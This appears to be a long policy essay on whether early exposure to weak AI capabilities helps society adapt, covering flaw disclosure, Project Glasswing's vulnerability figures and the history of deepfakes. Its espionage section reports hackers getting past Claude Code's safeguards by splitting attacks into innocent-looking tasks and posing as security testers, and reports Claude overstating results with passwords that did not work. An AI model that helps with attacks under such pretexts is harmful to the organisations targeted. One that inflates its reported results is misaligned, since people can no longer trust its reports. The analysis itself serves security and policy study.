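In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying the disclosure habits of computer security. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers would have got the information anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders can find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. Both are unusually easy in software, because a vendor can often write a patch quickly and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost.

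Other systems are harder to repair than software. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the locks of many offices and schools, which let someone with an ordinary key work out the building's master key. Vendors couldn't send out a patch for these locks, so building owners had to pay to replace them or live with the risk. Human habits are harder still to change. A company can't send out an update that changes how its customers react to a frightened voice on the phone, and each new employee has to learn the rule about ringing back.

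Publishing a software flaw also reveals a weakness in something the vendor owns and can repair. Releasing an AI model that can imitate voices reveals weaknesses in banks and families that the developer can't repair, and the people who must respond may not know about the release. The software precedent is therefore a poor guide to releasing AI capabilities, except when the capability is finding software flaws. Those flaws can be patched, although the repair backlog of 2026 showed that people can fall behind when AI finds them quickly.

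The timescales also differ. OpenBSD's developers needed years to get through the flaws in code that barely changed, whereas in 2026 the best AI models were gaining important cyber abilities within months. If a defence strengthens at OpenBSD's pace, the strong form could easily arrive too soon to meet the fifth condition.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

The precedent fits better when the weakness is in the AI model itself, as when somebody finds a jailbreak. The developer can then retrain the model or add a filter, much as a software vendor would patch a flaw.

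*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that AI companies are well behind software companies in handling reports of flaws. Researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell, and may lose their accounts or face legal action for looking. Longpre and colleagues recommend a standard form for reports, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a central body to pass reports on to every company affected.

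The last recommendation matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Conventional software has a similar problem when several vendors' products share a flawed component. Lin, Hassan and Adams found that the median fix for such flaws appeared four days after disclosure, but the typical gap between the first vendor's patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year. During that gap, attackers could study the first patch to learn how to attack products that still had the flaw.

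A repair to an AI model may also fix only the symptom. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT recite passages from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as a software researcher might. But they warned that blocking their method would leave the memorised text in the model, where somebody else might find another way to reach it. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by removing the faulty code, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove most flaws from a language model.

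### Whether safeguards have become harder to defeat

Ozment and Schechter thought the cost of finding a new flaw might measure security better than the number of reports. AISI has published a similar measure for AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes experts' attempts to find universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes to succeed against one model and more than seven hours against another released six months later.

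That is roughly a fortyfold increase, far faster than OpenBSD's improvement. But AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The comparison also covers only two models and one kind of misuse, biological weapons, which developers have put particular effort into guarding against. It doesn't establish that public exposure caused the improvement, since a developer could have added stronger filters after its own tests or because it expected the new model to be more dangerous.

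There is better evidence that exposing the safeguards themselves to attack can reveal where they fail. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype set of filters. By its account, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic learned about these weaknesses without anyone suffering a loss first. But the Fable 5 jailbreak of 2026 shows that a new frontier model can have a serious gap in its safeguards.

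None of this counts as adaptation, because the changes are inside the model. Stronger safeguards reduce the harm that a company's own model can do, and only while the company controls access to it. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and every new model has to be tested again. By contrast, a bank that stops accepting a voice as proof of identity is protected from voice impersonation by any model, including those built without safeguards.

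## What defenders did with early access to a strong cyber model

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing began giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The project is the best field test so far of whether defenders can use advance notice of a dangerous AI capability. A weaker form of the same danger had become known five months earlier.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

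In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

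The campaign fits the definition of a weak form quite well, since it did limited harm and AI's role was clear. But Anthropic could see that role only because the hackers were using its servers. If they had downloaded an open model, the victims would have found little to distinguish the attack from an ordinary one, because the hackers relied mostly on widely available tools.

Anthropic banned the accounts, told the victims and improved its systems for detecting such misuse. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Security researchers complained that the company had left out technical details, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, that organisations could have used to check their own networks.

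The best-documented changes in how companies handle software flaws came the next spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They followed a demonstration, not a loss, which counts against the idea that people act on losses and ignore demonstrations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the demonstration involved a much stronger model and some defenders got to use it.

### The adaptation buffer

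Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she points out that the best models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Permanently keeping a dangerous capability from criminals would therefore take increasingly intrusive controls. She would rather delay its spread and use the time to prepare. Better forecasts also help, because defenders can start sooner.

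Toner does not claim that this will always work, since the buffer could be too short or several threats could arrive at once. She also limits the idea to misuse and is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against an AI that escapes human control.

Current estimates put the buffer at a few months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index of general capability. That gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). On cyber tasks, the gap narrowed to the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

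The lower end of AISI's range comes from short tests of individual skills, in which the downloadable model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In the long simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. One long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI warns that these figures do not predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, one of the best downloadable models, was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards did nothing to stop the testers from using it for attacks. The buffer for this capability may therefore be longer than usual, but when it ends, attackers will probably be able to use the capability without any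 restrictions.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a similar "defenders window". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes it as a limited period when frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful attack capabilities become widespread. Toner's idea is broader because it includes preparations that need no AI, such as planning how to recover from a large cyberattack. Brockman's version suits OpenAI's interests because the company sells frontier AI, but it could still be right.

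### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Twelve companies took part at first, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

The partners did not have this kind of capability to themselves for long. On 23 April, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to developers. It became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By 9 July the public could also use Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

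Attackers who wanted to use these models still had to get past the developers' safeguards and risked losing their accounts. The head start in Gans's model of early access, when attackers do not have the AI at all, therefore lasted longer than 16 days. How much longer is unknown, because it depends on how well the safeguards worked.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Its May update counted the serious flaws at each stage:

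| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Some of the 530 were not among the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Of those reports, 175 counted as serious based only on the model's estimate.

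About 91 percent of the model's findings that people checked were real flaws, but only 62 percent were serious ones. The delays came from the human work of reporting and repairing flaws. Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed flaws, and maintainers had repaired only 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about.

Anthropic said the number of repairs was low because most of the reports were recent, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A few had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already repaired, which would leave out the slowest cases.

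Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The 271 flaws are about a sixth as many as Shi and colleagues counted over a decade, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of flaw.

Mozilla has staff who know the code and can send fixes to users themselves. Owning the code seems to matter more than having the best model. Anthropic said that in three weeks its customers had used Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, largely in their own code. Much of the benefit to these companies therefore did not depend on early access to Mythos Preview.

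### The dispute over the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote of the May figures that there was "something fishy about the data", and found it strange that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws. He objected to Anthropic asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, but a commenter pointed out that he could not know this without the same missing data.

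Anthropic publishes a dashboard with totals and a ledger of individual findings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck tried to check them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026). He reported that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, and that the ledger listed 202 of them as fixed while the dashboard gave 421. He could not reconcile the two counts and suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger without enough human review.

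By 2 November the gap was wider. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 findings and 629 repairs, but the ledger listed only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, so the dashboard's repair count is probably more accurate, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

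VulnCheck compares the repairs with all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is, because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them to maintainers. Maintainers had repaired about 12 percent of those. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and repairs it quietly, neither the dashboard nor the ledger includes it.

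Some of the delay is on Anthropic's side. By November reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an independent check. In October it released a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and sort through them themselves.

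This speeds up reporting by shifting more of the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had received 45 reports by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as minor ones. Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among the flaws with both ratings in the September ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

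### What companies and agencies changed

The open-source figures do not capture the scale of large software companies' response. By November 2026, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, began letting some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers had finished reviewing them.

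The American standards agency NIST used to add detailed analysis to most entries in the national database of software flaws, including more than 42,000 in 2025. Help Net Security reported in May that the agency now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in critical or government software. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but users of less prominent software may get less help.

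Faster patching also carries risks. An April update from Microsoft caused some servers that manage company logins to restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix. Companies test patches before installing them to catch such failures, but testing takes time. In the earlier notation, failures and testing both add to *a*, the cost of adapting.

Glasswing has also produced some evidence on Rescorla's question of how likely a second person is to find the same flaw. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, decided to release fixes more often because other researchers kept finding flaws that AI tools had already identified. By November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates. Some may repeat Anthropic's own findings, so the ledger doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often other people find the same flaw. If rediscovery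 is common, it would weaken Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone.

### Whether attacks increased

The best figures on attacks cover only the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 495 flaws whose exploitation first became known in that period, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45 percent. About 200 newly published flaws were attacked within 31 days, similar to the figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

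But the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The two results are compatible. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 10, 20, 120, 300 and 900 days after publication, so the median is 120 days. If the third delay were 80 days instead, the median would fall to 80, but still only two flaws would be attacked within a month of publication. The speed-up seems to have affected flaws that had been public for a while, which increases the risk to organisations that take months to install repairs.

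Garrity could attribute the discovery of 1,061 flaws to AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all flaws published in that period. He concluded that the danger had been real but modest, and that giving defenders advanced models was more likely to help them than to help attackers.

These figures cannot settle whether early access helped defenders. They end 12 weeks after Glasswing began, when few criminals could have had a comparable model, and evidence of an attack often emerges much later. A flat number of early attacks might mean that defenders were keeping up, or that attackers had enough older flaws to use that they didn't need new ones.

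Later reports are more worrying. In November Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant described at least one criminal operation in which AI turned newly released patches into working attacks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Arora and colleagues had inferred two decades earlier that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw. If AI makes this step quick and easy, defenders will have less time to install each patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Also in November, the American government gave its agencies three days to patch a newly published flaw in some versions of OpenSSH that attackers were already exploiting.

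These are reports of particular attacks, so they don't show how much the overall rate has changed. As of November, the American government's list of flaws that attackers had used included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026. Defenders can therefore leave many flaws for later if they can tell which ones attackers will choose. But past attacks may become a poor guide to what attackers will choose, because AI reduces the effort needed to exploit many flaws they used to ignore as too much work.

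Several of these sources have something to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI offer models for finding and repairing flaws, so they benefit if people believe AI is very good at this. Google sells protection against attackers. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, which is more valuable if most other flaws can wait. AISI, a government body, sells nothing, but it tested what the models could do, not how defenders used them.

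### Repairs and the deadline

Repairs have to reach users before the buffer ends. The security company Tuskira, which sells products in this field, estimated that large organisations take three to five months to install a repair after a flaw is privately reported, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). With a buffer of four to seven months, defenders have at most four months to find, check and report a flaw. If the buffer lasts four months and the repair takes five, the repair arrives a month late even when the flaw is reported on the first day.

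Tuskira also found that Anthropic was reporting about 25 flaws a day in the spring, while maintainers were visibly repairing about 1.5. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because repairs always come later than reports. But the backlog was still growing in the autumn. Between early September and 2 November, the dashboard's count of repairs rose by 208, or nearly four a day. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to repair the 4,458 remaining reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent them no more. If half of those reports needed no repair, the rest would still take more than a year and a half.

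The third of the five conditions held up best, since companies and agencies responded within weeks. The fourth held only for the flaws they repaired. The fifth is doubtful because, although Mozilla could repair flaws about as fast as AI found them, many volunteer projects could not, and large companies also depend on those projects' code.

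## How society adapted to deepfakes after 2017

Deepfakes are a test of how well society adapts to a danger that no software patch can remove. They are images, videos or recordings that AI has created or altered to make a real person appear to do or say something they never did.

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. The faces flickered and blurred at the edges, and making them took some skill and a good graphics card. People therefore had years of warning before fakes became hard to tell from real photographs. This makes deepfakes the longest-running example of a risky AI capability that first appeared in weak form.

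Warnings about deepfakes covered sexual images made without consent, fraud, deception in elections, and guilty people dismissing real evidence as fake. Society has coped very differently with these four harms, largely because only some of them depend on fooling people.

### Looking for flaws

One of the earliest defences against deepfakes was to look for mistakes in them. In June 2018 a team led by Siwei Lyu at the University at Albany reported that people in deepfakes hardly ever blinked. The software had learned from photographs, and few published photographs show people with their eyes shut. Counting blinks worked well on the videos of the time, but deepfakes with normal blinking appeared soon after the research was published. A forger only had to add pictures of closed eyes to the training material.

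Without help, people are now poor at recognising good fakes. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, put their average accuracy at 55.5 percent, with a margin of error that included the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 62 percent for audio, 57 percent for video and 53 percent for images, though these differences are also within the margins of error. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still pictures and found an accuracy of 56.1 percent, which was above chance. The two analyses differ more in statistical certainty than in their estimates of accuracy.

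People also tend to assume that what they see is real. *As good as chance* estimated that they recognise deepfakes only about 39 percent of the time. Someone who correctly identified 39 of 100 deepfakes and 72 of 100 real items would be right 55.5 percent of the time overall.

People's accuracy at detecting video deepfakes ranged from 23 to 87 percent across eight studies, according to *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022). Some of this variation probably comes from the quality of the fakes, so a good result on crude videos is weak evidence of how people would do with better ones. By October 2026, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) had found nine studies of realistic fake faces, many of which reported that untrained people did about as well as chance.

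Most deepfake detection experiments make the task easier than it is in real life by telling people to look for fakes. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed 1,093 British participants five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Of those who saw only genuine clips, 34.1 percent said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9 percent of those whose set included a well-made deepfake and who had not been warned about it.

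A third group knew in advance that at least one clip was fake, and 21.6 percent of them identified only the deepfake. Nearly half of the group said more than one clip was fake. So about two in five of those who chose a single clip were right, which is better than guessing but too low to rely on.

Training helps people detect deepfakes a bit better. In experiments that tried to improve detection, average accuracy was 65 percent in *As good as chance* and 62 percent in Stockner and colleagues' analysis. Some of that gain came from giving people AI tools. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes describe the results of such efforts as mixed.

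A model in Lewis and colleagues' paper shows that even 65 percent accuracy would be of little use to somebody scrolling through videos. Suppose one video in 100 is fake, and a viewer judges 65 percent of fakes and 65 percent of real videos correctly. Out of 10,000 videos, the viewer would catch 65 of the 100 fakes but also call 3,465 real ones fake. Fewer than 2 percent of the videos the viewer called fake would actually be fake.

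### Labelling the fakes

If people can't spot deepfakes, somebody else could label them. The EU's AI Act relies partly on this approach by requiring people who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether viewers disregard a video after learning that it is fake.

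In one of three experiments, people watched a fictional official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those who had just read that this particular video was a deepfake, and −0.29 for a control group who saw a version with background noise covering the confession. The warning therefore removed about 63 percent of the video's effect.

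A general reminder that deepfakes exist worked almost as well, with an average of 0.73. But it also made people doubt the genuine version of the video, lowering its average from 2.18 to 1.49.

These groups had only about 40 people each. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that, because the official was fictional, participants may have treated the video as part of a story they were supposed to go along with. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) was more favourable to labels. Labels seem worth having, but someone has to identify the fake first, and some of the damage remains after it is labelled.

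### Sexual images without consent

A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake, and an abuser can use it to threaten or harass them. So the flawed videos of 2017 were a weak form of the capability mainly because few people could make them. The strong form arrived with "nudification" apps, which let anyone with a photograph of a classmate digitally remove the classmate's clothes.

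Pornography was the first thing people made with deepfakes, so nobody had to predict that harm. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 percent were pornographic. Legislators were at least as worried about elections. That year Virginia, Texas and California became the first American states to pass laws on deepfakes. Virginia's law covered sexual images, Texas's covered elections, and California's covered both.

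| Date | Response | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub ban face-swapped pornography | Users who post it |
| July 2019 | Virginia extends its law on intimate images to fakes | People who share it maliciously |
| May 2025 | The US Take It Down Act makes publishing it a federal crime | People who publish it |
| May 2026 | The same act's removal duty takes effect | Platforms |
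| December 2026 | The EU bans AI systems that produce it | Providers and users of the tools |

The platform bans were quick, but they mostly moved the material elsewhere. A specialised website called MrDeepFakes opened soon after Reddit's ban and stayed online until May 2025, when its operators said a company they depended on had withdrawn its service.

Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate deepfake of an adult carries up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $53,088, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal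 rule, immediately sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

This procedure covers both real and fake images, so nobody has to work out whether an image is fake. The victim still has to find the image, say where it is and sign a request. The FTC's chairman also asked platforms to consider hashing, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). A hash is a short code calculated from an image. A platform can use it to block later copies and alert other platforms without passing on the image. Hashing should keep working however realistic fakes become, but it can't stop an abuser from generating a new picture.

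The Take It Down Act covers a computer-generated image only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one (National Law Review, *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect*, 2026), so it might not have covered many of the crude videos that started the problem. An ordinary swimsuit picture probably wouldn't count as intimate under the act.

That second limit matters because of what happened in early 2026 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI had built into the social network X. Many users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by putting them in bikinis or undressing them. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the number of non-consensual explicit images that Grok helped generate in the millions, but does not explain how they were counted. X then announced limits on the tool, and several countries restricted access to X, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The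 EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026).

The Grok episode is strong evidence that early exposure is not enough. Eight years after the Reddit videos, xAI almost certainly knew about this misuse, and it controlled the system that made the images. Yet it added the new limits only after a public outcry.

The outcry may have hastened stricter laws. The EU's first bans on AI practices, which took effect in February 2025, covered eight practices, including social scoring and some kinds of emotion detection, but not sexual deepfakes, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026, providers have been banned from offering systems in the EU that can make sexual deepfakes unless they have adequate safeguards, and that using a system to make them is also illegal.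 Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing images after the harm was done was not nearly enough (*Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, 2026). Restricting the tools makes sense for this harm, because a victim can't undo classmates or colleagues having seen a picture. Enforcement may be difficult, though, because some national authorities may lack the necessary legal powers and, as Entrevue notes, some platforms are based outside the EU. Safeguards in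 a commercial app also don't affect a model that somebody has downloaded and modified.

In the United States, such laws also face constitutional objections. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued to block the ban in July 2026. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for Grok or nudification apps but thinks the Minnesota law is far too broad to survive.

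Early warning did little good for the people who needed it most. The harm was visible within weeks, yet federal criminal law took more than seven years to address it, and the platforms' legal duty took another year. In that time, people downloaded apps that make pornographic deepfakes hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue. Almost all the victims were women and girls. They had no say in whether society should learn from a weak form of the technology, and the harm to them was serious and hard to recover from. The laws might have come even later without those early cases, but that is a small benefit from so much warning.

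### Fraud by cloned voice or video

Warnings that deepfakes would be used for fraud were largely right. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call from what sounded like his boss at the German parent company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues. A loss at the Italian bank Fideuram in 2026 came to €95 million.

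These cases show what criminals can do but not how often they do it. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic figures are lacking, and without them nobody can say whether defences have kept losses lower than they would otherwise have been.

In the Arup case, the employee was suspicious of the first message, which asked for a secret transaction, until a video call settled the doubts. Seeing a colleague's face used to be a sensible check, but once AI could fake a face in a meeting, relying on that check made the fraud more convincing.

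In July 2024, a manager at Ferrari got a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up. The manager had noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical, so a flaw in the imitation played a part. But the question would also have worked against a perfect imitation, as would calling back on a known number.

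Checks that test whether a caller knows something or controls a particular phone line will probably outlast advice about robotic speech or strange blinking, mainly because a better voice model provides neither the knowledge nor the line. The evidence for these checks is limited to this reasoning and individual cases, since nobody seems to have compared losses at firms that use them with losses at similar firms that don't. They can fail if a criminal has read the victim's messages or persuades an employee to skip the usual procedure because the matter is urgent.

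Who pays for fraud depends on the country. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, whether or not AI was involved. That gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, however convincing the fake. In September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission was still asking whether to change its impersonation rule to address online advertising practices that help such scams.

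Companies have adapted to deepfake payment fraud better than society did to sexual deepfakes, partly because companies lose their own money when a payment check fails. Private individuals, who have no finance department to require a second approval, have adapted less well than companies.

### Deception in elections

Many people expected a fake video to swing an election, perhaps by appearing the night before the vote. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result, and California passed a similar restriction covering 60 days.

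A well-known early attempt to use a deepfake in war came in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky call this a near miss, largely because the video was too poor to fool many people. Ukraine's government had also warned the public two weeks earlier to expect such a fake.

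In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its existing restrictions on robocalls covered AI voices. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. The commission could move fast because it only had to apply a law from 1991. The restrictions apply to calls that use an artificial voice without the recipient's consent, whether or not anyone believes the voice is real.

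Deepfakes have not so far caused the mass deception that people feared. Meta said that AI-made content was less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and the figure leaves out anything its fact-checkers did not rate.

Political deepfakes might never have been as dangerous as people feared, so adaptation may deserve little of the credit for limiting their harm. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which they were about as deceptive as false stories in other formats. Viewers did best on a deepfake of President Trump announcing his resignation just before an election, which 89 percent identified as fake. The more scandalous an invented event was, the less people believed it. Viewers evidently used their sense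 of what was plausible, which should still help when the picture is perfect.

A modest lie may be more effective, and a deepfake can hurt a candidate without convincing anyone. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. The harm falls on the person depicted, as it does with sexual deepfakes. Female politicians who have appeared in fake pornography have suffered both kinds of harm. According to Entrevue, a German think tank counted fifty members of the European Parliament linked to such material.

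Elections are an ambiguous case for the inoculation argument. Weak deepfakes did little harm, but nobody knows whether exposure to them made society more resistant to stronger ones or whether the threat was smaller than expected.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted a further harm, which they called the liar's dividend. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more plausibly claim that real evidence is fake. This possibility complicates the inoculation argument, because the public awareness that is supposed to protect people also makes the lie believable.

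The suspicion that a video is a deepfake can be dangerous even if the video is real. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of sight after a stroke when his government released a video of him at the end of 2018. Opponents said the video was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Later analyses found no good evidence that the video was fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a former politician said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false and misleading. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

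Both replies reduced the damage to the politician from written reports. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a claim that the story was fake. The effect was similar among supporters and opponents of the politician's party. The last experiment used a clearer question about belief, and the replies lowered the share of people who thought the politician had really made the remark from 44 percent to about 35 percent.

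The claims mostly failed against video. The only exception was the reply blaming opponents, which had a small effect in November 2022 but not in February 2021. That might be an early sign that people were coming to trust video less as they heard more about deepfakes, or it might be chance.

Schiff and colleagues also compared claims of fakery with plain denials that didn't mention misinformation. Claims of fakery did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Politicians have always been able to deny things, and in 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, an American mayor and a Spanish minister dismissed recordings or photographs as fake. The experiments therefore show that lying about evidence can help politicians, but not that deepfakes have made it much more effective.

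A later experiment suggests that video may no longer protect as well against false denials. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in early 2024 genuine footage of an American state politician slurring their words, with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read a reply in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at a little over 4, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the footage.

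The participants were mostly students, all German, and knew little about the politicians. The alternative was also an apology, whereas in the American video experiments it was silence. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, which would lower anyone's rating. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap between the two groups (0.20 of 1.22 points), so much of the rest may reflect the damage done by apologising.

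Neither the American nor the German study found that a single false claim of fakery reduced trust in the media compared with silence. Only the American study found a drop in trust compared with an apology. Years of such claims could have a larger effect, but an experiment lasting a few minutes can't measure it.

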